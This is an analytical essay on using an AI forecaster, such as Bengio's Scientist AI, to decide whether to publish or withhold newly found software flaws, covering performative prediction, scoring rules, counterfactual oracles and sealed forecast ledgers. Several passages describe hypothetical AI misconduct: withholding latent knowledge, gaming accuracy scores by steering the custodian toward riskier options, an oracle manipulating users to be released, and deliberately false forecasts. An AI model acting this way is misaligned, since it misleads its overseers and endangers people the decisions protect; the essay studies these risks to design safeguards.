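Even a predictor without goals may leave some of what it has learned out of its answers. Suppose its internal calculations reflect the link between the backup program and the library, but it has mostly learned to answer questions about hospital security as human experts do. It might then omit the backup program because the experts would omit it. To the custodian, this would look just like shared ignorance. Getting a model to report what it has learned, instead of what a person would say, is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which Paul Christiano and his colleagues described in 2021.

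Part of the Scientist AI design is meant to address this. The predictor has to judge whether the claims in its data are true, so it gets practice judging facts even on subjects where the data contain only people's claims. The final answer also depends on the probabilities of the intermediate statements, so training penalises a reassuring explanation that doesn't support the answer.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that this isn't a full solution. He says the system may know something and fail to report it, but people can trust it when it is confident that a statement is true or false. For uncertain events, the custodian can ask about the probability itself, such as whether the chance of a disaster after publication is below 0.2%. Given the data and the prior, that statement is either true or false. If the system isn't sure, Bengio would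 treat the action as unsafe and not take it.

The July 2026 paper makes this idea more precise by counting an answer as a failure if, for example, the predictor gives a probability below 5% when the ideal posterior is above 10%. Such failures become rare with enough training if the predictor converges towards the posterior on the questions people actually ask. For disasters with a probability near 0.2%, the custodian would need failures to be rare at much lower thresholds, which could take far more training.

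The failures are also "rare" only as a share of all questions. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining failures to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments enter a new range of conditions. A finding that nobody else has made is more likely than most questions to involve such conditions. With software flaws, holding back whenever the predictor is unsure isn't always safer.

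Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, mentions broader criticisms that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons, and questions whether an AI could predict the world if it couldn't model itself. The July 2026 design partly addresses that question because its predictor forecasts the effects of the system's own released answers, but it doesn't show that the forecasts would be accurate.

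Answering a question after his talk, Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be the meaning of the unobserved statements. The predictor might use a sentence such as "this flaw gives attackers control of the server" to mean something slightly different from what people mean by it. Its probabilities could then be consistent with each other and still mislead the custodian. Bengio has arguments for why this shouldn't happen, but he can't completely rule it out. He suggests testing whether the predictor's statements mean the same as they do to an ordinary language model. This test could detect a change of meaning on familiar subjects, but it would be less useful for a new finding whose mechanism the ordinary model doesn't understand.

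## What happens when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts?

Even a predictor that understood a finding perfectly and reported everything it had learned could change the outcome it forecasts, because people act on forecasts. Suppose the custodian reads a forecast that others will probably find the library flaw within six months. The custodian may decide that secrecy is pointless and publish, after which nobody can discover the flaw independently. Or the forecast may leak and prompt a rival team to start looking for the flaw.

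The custodian's decision also determines which forecasts anyone can check. If it publishes the flaw, it will never learn how long the secret would have lasted, and if it withholds the flaw, it will never learn what harm publication would have done. This would be true even if the custodian ignored the forecasts and chose at random.

### Forecasts that change the world

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast self-fulfilling when this influence makes it come true and self-negating when the influence prevents it from coming true. A leaked forecast that attracts rivals is self-fulfilling, while one that leads the custodian to publish is self-negating.

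*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should negate themselves. If the predictor warns of attacks on hospitals, and the hospitals prevent them by repairing their servers, the warning was useful, and a custodian who counted it as a false alarm would be wrong to penalise the predictor.

Performative effects also make past data less reliable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes them as changes in the data caused by deploying a model. A predictor trained on rediscoveries from years when nobody acted on such forecasts may do worse once many custodians act on them.

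Perdomo and colleagues therefore judge predictions against the outcomes that follow when people act on them. Scientist AI has a similar condition for each answer it releases. If *q* is the released probability that *y* is true, given the context *x*, then

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

The right-hand side is the predictor's estimate given that the system releases *q*. Bengio and colleagues note that several values of *q* may satisfy this condition, or none.

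#### An example with two consistent answers

Suppose that the custodian asks for the chance that another group will publish the library flaw within 12 months if the custodian withholds it, and that the answer is sure to leak to rival teams. If the answer is 50% or more, the rivals conclude that they could find the flaw and start looking, and the chance is 70%. If the answer is lower, they don't look, and the chance is 20%.

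When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose an event would have a 20% chance of happening if the forecast were 20% or 40%, and a 70% chance if the forecast were 70%. Forecasts of 20% and 70% would then both be correct, while a forecast of 40% would be wrong because it would make the chance 20%.

Ordinary code around the predictor has to choose between the two correct answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. Here that would probably be 20%, since fewer people would then be looking for the flaw. This choice seems sensible, but it also determines whether the custodian publishes or withholds. In the decision model, publishing costs 10 million dollars, while withholding costs 3.9 million if the chance is 20% and 12.4 million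 if it is 70%. The custodian should therefore see both answers and the reason for the choice.

The predictor's track record wouldn't show that a choice had been made, because a system that always released the higher answer would be as well calibrated as one that always released the lower. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no feasible test could distinguish from the truth. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a predictor's forecasts have had little influence.

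#### An example with none

Now suppose the forecast doesn't leak, but the custodian follows the decision model strictly and publishes whenever the predicted chance of rediscovery is at least 55%. It asks the predictor, "Will another group independently publish this flaw within 12 months?" without specifying whether it will publish the flaw itself. The chance is 70% if the custodian withholds the flaw. Publishing lowers it to 2%, which is the chance that another group's paper is already on its way.

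No answer is correct once the custodian acts on it. If the answer is 55% or more, the custodian publishes the flaw, and the correct answer becomes 2%. If the answer is lower, the custodian withholds the flaw, and the correct answer becomes 70%.

In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would have the system release the value that comes closest to satisfying the condition. An answer of 54% is 16 percentage points too low, while 55% is 53 points too high. The system would therefore release a number just under 55%, and the custodian would withhold the flaw. This least inaccurate answer leads to the wrong decision, because publishing does less harm when the chance of rediscovery is 70%.

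The problem comes from the sudden change at 55%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that a consistent answer always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For example, the custodian could publish with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 50% to one at a forecast of 60%. The consistent answer would then be 52.6%, and the custodian would publish about a quarter of the time.

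A simpler question is what will happen if the custodian withholds the flaw, because the answer doesn't depend on the custodian's threshold for publishing. The predictor can report 70% even if the custodian then publishes, but nobody can check that forecast once the flaw is public.

#### Why accuracy scores can reward the wrong answer

A forecaster trained to be accurate may avoid the consistent answer even when there is exactly one. Suppose leaks make the chance of rediscovery equal to 20% plus half the forecast. The only consistent answer is 40%, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%.

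The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% makes the true chance 40% and has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% makes the true chance 20% and has an expected score of 0.20. The forecaster therefore scores best by answering 0%, even though that is 20 percentage points too low, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

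The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so honest probabilities get the best expected score as long as forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can lose this property when forecasts do have influence. In their simplified simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs rules that avoid this in a model that includes audits of the expert.

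Scientist AI shouldn't have this incentive if its training ignores the consequences of its answers, as intended. An ordinary language model could acquire it if its developers rewarded it for the accuracy of forecasts that people had already acted on.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

A custodian who avoids all these problems still can't score most of its forecasts. The table gives four invented findings and shows which forecasts anyone can score after a year:

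| Finding | Decision | What happened | Rediscovery if withheld | Serious attack if withheld | Serious attack if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library flaw | Withheld | Another group published it after eight months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail server flaw | Withheld | Nobody else published it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Browser flaw | Published at once | Attackers used it within three weeks | No | No | Yes |
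| Router flaw | Told only to the maker, then published with a fix after three months | No known attacks | First three months only | No | No |

The last column covers immediate publication without a fix, so the router flaw doesn't test it. No finding has a "yes" in both columns about attacks. Uplift is the difference between the two attack forecasts, so nobody can score an uplift forecast for any single finding.

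Data of this kind have *selective labels*, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, because the custodian used the forecasts to decide what to withhold. If it publishes every finding whose predicted chance of rediscovery is at least 55%, it can never score those forecasts.

A forecast that affects its own outcome can hide an expensive error. Suppose the predictor gives 100 findings a 70% chance of rediscovery within a year, but the true chance is 30%. The custodian publishes all 100 at a cost of 10 million dollars each, when withholding them would have cost 5.7 million each. It loses 430 million dollars compared with withholding and sees no sign of a mistake. If the predictor instead reports 30% when the true chance is 70%, the custodian withholds the findings and can see the error when other groups publish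 about 70 of them within the year.

The custodian is therefore much more likely to discover that it wrongly withheld a finding than that it wrongly published one. If it responds by raising all its rediscovery forecasts, more findings will cross the threshold for publication, and it will have even fewer outcomes to check.

### Can a forecaster gain by steering the decision?

Missing outcomes also affect incentives. If the custodian scores a forecaster only on the option the custodian takes, the forecaster can sometimes improve its score by misleading the custodian about the other option.

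Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 95% chance of a serious attack if the custodian publishes a flaw and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The custodian always takes the option with the lower forecast and scores that forecast with the Brier score. If the forecaster is honest, the custodian withholds the flaw, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports a 99% chance of an attack after withholding, the custodian publishes, and the expected penalty on the 95% forecast is only about 0.05. The forecaster gets a better score by steering the custodian towards the more dangerous option, because the outcome of that option is easier to predict.

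Researchers first studied this problem in *decision markets*, where several experts forecast the results of each option, a decision-maker then chooses an option, and the experts earn money for accuracy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. In the market's current forecast, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

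An honest expert would correct the forecast for solar, and the company would choose wind. The expert would earn nothing, because nobody can test the correction and the forecast for wind was already right. The expert can earn more by also claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for improving the solar forecast.

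Changing the scoring rule doesn't easily solve this. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied the case where the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats success and failure alike, gives a single expert suitable incentives, but they constructed an asymmetric rule that does. However, as Chen and colleagues explain, an expert has no reason to be accurate about an action that nobody will test, so no rule can fully reward honesty about every option if the decision-maker always follows the forecasts.

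#### Paying the forecaster for good outcomes

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask what a decision-maker can achieve if it always follows an expert's recommendation. They propose giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Each share might pay one dollar for every unit of benefit the decision-maker receives, so the expert gains by recommending the best action. If the price rises with each share, the expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than it expects to receive from it. The number of shares it buys shows how good it expects the result to be.

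For a custodian, that would mean rewarding the predictor when little harm occurs. One serious drawback, which Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, is that the method can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected benefit is, not about the probability of a particular outcome. The custodian might learn that the expected loss is 10 million dollars, but the predictor would have no incentive to reveal whether this average includes a small chance of a disaster.

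Shares would also give the predictor a stake in the outcome, which Scientist AI's training rule is meant to prevent. Giving shares makes sense for a human consultant whose other interests are fairly harmless, but it is much riskier for a system that might look for unexpected ways to raise the shares' value.

### Would choosing at random help?

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honest incentives by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing each score by the probability of the option it took. If the custodian has a 1% chance of publishing a flaw and does so, the forecaster's penalty is multiplied by 100. On average, these rare large penalties exactly make up for the times when the custodian doesn't publish, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the custodian could test both options.

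Suppose the custodian in the earlier example chooses the option with the lower forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. An honest forecaster now has an expected penalty of about 0.30 (0.25 for withholding plus 0.05 for publishing). A forecaster that raises its forecast for withholding to 99% has an expected penalty of about 0.54, because it can no longer avoid a test of the false forecast by influencing the decision.

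The custodian can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as they like, but it can't be zero. For a severe hazard, even a small chance is unacceptable. Suppose a finding would help people make a virus more dangerous, and publishing it would cause an expected 10 billion dollars of harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of publication would add 10 million dollars of expected harm for this finding alone, only to preserve the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. The custodian would also have to publish the finding if the random draw selected that option, even if everyone was sure that publication would be a disaster.

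Bluffing about random publication probably wouldn't avoid this. Chen and colleagues note that experts only need to believe that the decision-maker will score them in the right way, but a predictor good enough to forecast the behaviour of criminals could probably also forecast that the custodian would never publish such a finding at random.

Choosing at random whether to publish or withhold is more reasonable for ordinary software flaws near the break-even point. If the chance of rediscovery within a year is 50%, withholding costs 9.2 million dollars in the decision model and publishing costs 10 million. Publishing such a flaw instead of withholding it would therefore add only about 0.8 million dollars of expected harm, and the custodian would see some outcomes it couldn't otherwise observe. This wouldn't fully restore the incentive to forecast honestly, since a forecaster could avoid the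 tests by keeping its forecasts away from 50%. The custodian would also learn little about how well the predictor judges severe hazards.

#### Alternatives to random decisions

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking forecasters about observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option. The decision-maker can score these forecasts whichever option it chooses, so it doesn't have to choose at random. The trial with two teams of testers is similar, though it rewards forecasters for predicting testers rather than criminals.

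Another possible approach is to have forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers two or more forecasters with zero-sum scores, so that one gains what the others lose. For each option, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast. Suppose one forecaster falsely claims that withholding the flaw has a 99% chance of leading to an attack, while its rival honestly reports 50%. The custodian uses the 50% forecast and withholds the flaw, and the dishonest forecaster loses to its rival.

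*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that under this arrangement the decision-maker chooses its preferred action in any equilibrium. The forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the options it doesn't take, because they gain nothing by lying about them but aren't penalized for carelessness either. Uplift depends on both options, so the custodian could make the right decision and still have a poor estimate of uplift. Competition also wouldn't expose an error that both forecasters share.

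### What if nobody reads the forecast?

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to stop a forecast from influencing its own score. An *oracle* is an AI that people confine to answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its users into releasing it, so they designed a *counterfactual oracle* that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

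Each time the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, in an "erasure", the system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer had no influence, its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

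Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the unread case almost perfectly, but its forecasts stayed wrong when people read them. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network would forecast 6, and the company would earn 7.8 once people read it. Scientist AI's consistency condition gives a forecast of 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

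#### Does the idea fit rediscovery and uplift?

The counterfactual oracle fits rediscovery fairly well. Suppose the custodian seals a random 5% of its rediscovery forecasts without reading them and withholds those findings for a year. With 400 findings a month, it would have 240 outcomes from a year's findings, including some with high forecasts that would normally have led to publication. These would provide the outcomes its record lacks for forecasts above 55%. If the forecasts it does read never leak, they should also be close to the numbers it needs for its decisions.

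Some of the sealed findings would be urgent, though, and withholding those would do more harm than publishing them. The custodian also couldn't ask a second oracle about a sealed finding, because Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. And the automatic judge would count only published discoveries.

A counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when its forecast is erased unread, doesn't suit forecasts of uplift. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The equivalent test for the harm caused by publication is to publish the finding without reading the forecast of that harm. Like choosing at random whether to publish, this could release a dangerous finding, and the custodian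 wouldn't have the forecast as a warning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's model of the world. A custodian can do something similar with Scientist AI by asking what would happen if the system released no forecast. Either way, the custodian can read every answer, so urgent findings don't have to stay sealed. But these answers depend on the system's model of a world without its forecasts, and the custodian would still need some real sealed forecasts to check whether that model is accurate.

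## How could a custodian check the forecasts and limit the damage from errors?

A custodian can score some of its forecasts without publishing anything dangerous, provided it writes them down before deciding what to do with a finding. For the flaw in the file-unpacking library, the record would contain the exact questions, the predictor's probabilities for several dates, the predictor's version, and the rule for judging whether another group has found the same flaw. The custodian would add its decision afterwards. When somebody else publishes the flaw, the custodian would score the forecast under the recorded rule.

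Outsiders have little reason to trust a record that the custodian can edit, but the custodian can't publish the record while the flaw is secret. A *hash commitment* solves most of this problem. The custodian runs the text of the record through a public mathematical function and publishes the result, a string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the forecast would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that matches it. Once the flaw is public, the custodian releases the text, and anyone can run the function on it to confirm that it hasn't changed since the string was published.

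If the custodian sealed only a short text, such as "rediscovery within 12 months: 30%", an outsider could compute the string for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the text prevents this.

### Anthropic's ledger of findings

Anthropic already uses hash commitments for software flaws. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about flaws and exploits they couldn't yet describe, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They noted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents until someone opens the file, which could be empty.

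The company now keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which it computes with a function named SHA-3-512. According to Anthropic, the sealed text for each finding includes a description, the location in the code, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside security firm. The public sees more at each stage:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | The hash and the commitment date |
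| After the report to the maintainer | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, usually with the full sealed text |

By 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by its models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received reports of 5,087 flaws, some without an outside review, and had patched 629 of them.

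These hashes commit Anthropic to its findings. The sealed fields don't include a forecast of when others would reach the same finding, but adding one would take only another line of text. The ledger already treats severity ratings roughly as a custodian should treat forecasts. If a firm revises its rating after the hash, the finding's public page shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

A ledger of forecasts would need stricter dates than Anthropic uses for flaws. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. This matters little for proving that a flaw existed, but a forecast sealed after the outcome is worthless. The custodian should publish each hash on the day of the forecast and give a copy to an outside body.

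The custodian should also explain its withdrawals. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the ledger keeps the hash but shows no reason. A custodian that could withdraw forecasts without explanation might seal several for one flaw and open only the most accurate. Unintentional duplicates can also distort the results. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others. If five entries describe the same flaw, a single paper from a rival would count as five rediscoveries.

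The ledger might already contain some evidence about rediscovery. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity noticed several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer, perhaps because someone else had found them first. He also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. If Anthropic had sealed a forecast for each of these flaws, it could have scored those forecasts.

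### Scoring secrets that haven't ended

After a year, most withheld findings will probably still be secret. The custodian can't assume that nobody will ever rediscover them, but excluding them would leave only early rediscoveries. Statisticians call such data *censored*, meaning that the event hadn't happened when observation stopped. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with most patients still alive, and they use survival analysis to account for how long they observed each patient.

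Here are five invented findings that a custodian withheld at first:

| Finding | Forecast mean rediscovery time | Time observed | Why observation stopped | Expected rediscoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library flaw | 3 years | 8 months | Another group published it | 0.22 |
| Mail server flaw | 2 years | 12 months | Still secret today | 0.50 |
| Router flaw | 1 year | 3 months | The custodian published it with a fix | 0.25 |
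| Camera flaw | 7 years | 7 months | Another group published it | 0.08 |
| Database flaw | 10 years | 30 months | Still secret today | 0.25 |

The last column is the observed time divided by the forecast mean, which assumes the decision model's constant rate. The column adds up to 1.3 and the custodian saw two rediscoveries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The findings spent a combined 60 months under observation and two were rediscovered, so the estimated mean rediscovery time is 30 months. A custodian who averaged only the two rediscovered findings would get 7.5 months, and would then wrongly conclude from the decision model that publishing such flaws was safer.

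Comparing two forecasters requires a score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cut-off to the forecast as to the data. For a finding that is still secret after a year, the logarithmic score is −ln of the forecast probability that it would stay secret at least that long. For a rediscovered finding, it is −ln of the probability density that the forecast gave to the rediscovery date. Lower scores are better. With time in years, the five forecasts in the table score 4.35 in total. Using the same forecast of three years for every finding would score 3.86, mainly because the predictor gave seven years to a flaw that somebody published in seven months. Five findings are far too few to conclude that the constant forecast is better.

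The method requires that, among findings with the same known characteristics, the date when observation stops carries no information about when rediscovery would have happened. Custodians could easily break this condition. Suppose the custodian published the router flaw because it had heard that a rival was close to finding it. If it does this regularly, findings that others were about to reach will drop out of its record, and secrets will seem to last longer than they do. The custodian should log such rumours as they arrive and account for them when scoring the forecasts. The problem doesn't arise for findings that it chooses at random and withholds for a fixed period.

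Jonkers and colleagues also found that some scoring methods ranked a worse forecast above the true one when the correction for missing data came from the forecast under test. The custodian should estimate that correction from its own records of when it stopped observing past findings.

#### What RAND's data can and can't show

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of about 200 secret software flaws, used survival analysis because some of the flaws were still secret. It estimated that a quarter became public within 1.51 years and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years, with an average of 6.9 years. If flaws became public at a constant rate with the same average, the first two figures would be about 2.0 and 9.6 years. A constant rate therefore fits the long-lasting secrets well but underestimates how many become public early, so a custodian should check forecasts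 for the first few months separately.

The data still leave out secret rediscoveries, and Ablon calls the overlap between rival private collections "a big unknown". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says the study's measure may overstate the risk of secret rediscovery in some respects. After a flaw becomes public, a custodian could find some of the missing cases by asking defenders to search old logs for earlier attacks. This search would miss rivals who found the flaw but never used it, or who left no trace.

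### How slowly evidence builds up

Suppose the predictor gives many findings a 10% chance of rediscovery within a year, when the true chance is 20%. The custodian would need about 69 of these findings to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, using a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would expect about seven rediscoveries within the year if the forecasts were right and about 14 if the true chance were 20%.

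The standard approximation for the number of cases is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *q* the true one. Each row below tests for an event that is twice as likely as the forecast:

| Forecast | True chance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 69 |
| 1% | 2% | About 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 8,000 |

A custodian that withholds six findings a month that each have a 10% forecast would need almost a year to collect 69 of them, and another year to learn the outcome of the last one. By then it will probably have replaced the predictor. A predictor that finds 400 flaws a month would provide findings much faster, but each would still take a year to resolve.

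These numbers hold only if the findings are independent, but one new open-weight model could lead to dozens of rediscoveries in the same month. If findings come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the custodian needs 2.8 times as many cases, or about 193 instead of 69.

Forecasts for severe findings are the hardest to check because there are fewer such findings. If a custodian has withheld 20 severe findings for a year and nobody has rediscovered any, the true yearly chance of rediscovery could still be as high as 14%. The custodian will therefore have to assume that a predictor that is well calibrated on mild flaws is also well calibrated on severe ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, and one reason to doubt it is that outsiders rediscovered severe browser flaws more often than mild ones. A custodian could first check whether a correction learned from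 medium-severity flaws improves the forecasts for high-severity ones. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to work for critical flaws, let alone for biological findings.

### Can past findings speed this up?

The custodian could backtest the predictor on flaws that became public after its training ended. For each flaw, the custodian would show the predictor only what the first discoverer knew, then compare its forecasts with what happened. This would produce hundreds of scores in a day.

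The obvious danger is that the predictor remembers the outcome, and even partial memory can greatly improve its score. Suppose that without any memory it would give a 30% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. If something in its training data moves the forecast halfway towards the right answer, to 65%, the score improves to 0.12. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* derives that, in general, extracting half of a leaked answer brings three quarters of the benefit of knowing it completely.

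Researchers often check for this by comparing scores from before and after the end of training. The same paper shows that this comparison can mislead. It reports a test of five leading models on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's training ended. No model could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training than about later months. A custodian that tests its predictor on flaws from the first month after training will therefore overestimate how well the predictor will forecast a year later, even if nothing has leaked.

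The paper recommends looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly where training ends, or comparing the predictor with a similar model that can't have seen any of the answers.

The choice of test cases can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed. If a custodian collected its test cases from news stories about flaws that two groups had found, the right answer would always be "rediscovered". Maintainers' records would be a better source because they give the date of each report, including reports of flaws that nobody else sent in before the fix. The custodian can treat those flaws as censored.

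Letting the predictor search the web also risks exposing it to information from after the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that later material gets past date filters because web pages' recorded dates are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a subtler case in which the search engine returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the question only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which came after the supposed forecast date. Similarly, a search about a software flaw might rank an old page about an obscure function highly because a later attack made the function famous. Searching only a fixed collection of documents saved before the flaw became public avoids both problems.

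Even a clean backtest uses flaws that became public, usually ones found by other people or models. It can expose a bad predictor quickly, but it can't replace the sealed record of the predictor's own secret findings.

### Other people's forecasts

A second predictor is most useful if it was trained on different data, since models from different companies still share many errors. Averaging the two forecasts would hide how far apart they are, which is the most useful information. If one predictor forecasts rediscovery of the library flaw in six months and the other in seven years, the custodian should find out which intermediate statement they differ on, or run a rediscovery trial.

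Human forecasts can help in the same way, but only if people make them before they see the predictor's number. Someone who has just read "30%" will tend to answer near it. Each person should therefore seal a forecast too, so that the custodian can later score people and predictor on the same findings. Five experts couldn't assess 400 flaws a month, but they could assess a random 20, plus any that look severe.

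### Margins and expiry dates

In the decision model, publishing and withholding have equal expected harm when the chance of rediscovery within a year is about 55%. A custodian that doubts its forecasts could treat any between 45% and 65% as undecided and act only on those outside that range. Within the range, choosing the wrong one of the two options adds less than 2 million dollars in expected harm.

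In undecided cases, the custodian can do better by telling only the library's maintainers. At the break-even point, this costs about 7.7 million dollars, compared with 10 million for either alternative. The cost hardly changes with the rediscovery time, so the custodian can choose this option when it has little confidence in its forecasts. This works only if the maintainers can write a fix and keep the finding secret until the fix is ready.

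An expiry date limits how long a bad forecast can do damage. Suppose the custodian reconsiders every withheld finding after three months. If the mean rediscovery time is three years, as the predictor forecast, there is an 8% chance that somebody finds the flaw before the review. If the mean is actually six months, the chance is 39%. The review often comes too late in the second case, but without an expiry date the custodian could rely on a bad forecast for years. A forecast should also expire early after an event such as the release of a stronger model.

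The 2023 figures from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence showed that reviews change decisions. But as Zero Day points out, the office's report omits how many flaws officials reviewed and how many they kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate how often a review leads to disclosure. A custodian should publish all these totals.

An expiry date also needs an automatic consequence, because if a custodian's forecasts can expire without one, the findings will probably stay secret. Anthropic aims to publish details of a software flaw 90 days after reporting it, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. For critical flaws that attackers are already using, it aims for a fix within seven days. Once a patch exists, it generally waits another 45 days before giving full technical details. Garrity complained that these rules and their exceptions make the real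 deadline unclear, and he counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication.

### Should a forecast only ever delay publication?

One cautious rule would let the predictor's forecast delay publication but never authorise it. People would decide whether to publish before seeing the forecast. A forecast of high uplift could then hold back a finding they had decided to publish, but a forecast of low uplift or early rediscovery couldn't release one they had decided to withhold. A forecast that mistakenly understated the danger would therefore not cause any extra findings to be published.

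The rule suits a method for making a virus more dangerous when no defence is expected soon. Publishing can't be undone, whereas a delay based on a wrong forecast mainly slows research.

It fails for the library flaw, because delay leaves the servers exposed. If the mean rediscovery time is six months, a predictor that wrongly forecasts seven years could add 5.1 million dollars of expected harm without authorising anything. A predictor with goals of its own could give such a forecast deliberately.

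Long delays also happen without any forecast. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. Garrity estimated that working through the 23,019 candidates then on the list would take about 2.4 years at the early pace, and he expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in that time. Delaying reports further because of forecasts could do more harm than the forecasts prevent.

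A better version of the rule would limit each delay and let a forecast delay only public release, never a private warning to the people who can fix the flaw. In the decision model, holding the flaw for three months before publishing it costs at most 2.5 million dollars more than publishing at once, even if attackers already have it and nobody works on a defence in the meantime. With a mean rediscovery time of six months, the extra cost is about 0.5 million dollars. Findings with no possible defence could have longer delays, with a review at the end of each.

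### The analysis can be dangerous too

A good uplift analysis covers what attackers lack and whether the finding supplies it. For the library flaw, it might include the name of the hospital backup program that contains an old copy of the library, or the one step that has stopped a criminal group from building its attack. A thief might learn more from this analysis than from the flaw itself.

The questions can leak information too. For example, "Will anyone else find the error in how this library reads file headers?" reveals where to look, and working that out can be most of the effort of finding the error. Even a forecast alone can attract rivals if it leaks. The custodian should therefore keep the question, forecast and reasoning sealed together until the finding is public, or longer if the reasoning describes unrepaired weaknesses.

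Few people need to see the full analysis. Maintainers need to know the flaw and a deadline, but not which criminal groups could exploit it. An expert who estimates how quickly hospitals install updates doesn't need to know which function contains the error. Only a small group would read the full analysis, on computers without an internet connection, and the custodian would log each time someone opened it.

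These limits make errors harder to catch, because an expert who sees only part of the analysis may not notice what is missing from the rest. A hospital technician might know about the backup program but never hear that the library matters. The custodian could ask the technician to list all the software that opens compressed files, and include several unrelated questions to hide which answer it needs.
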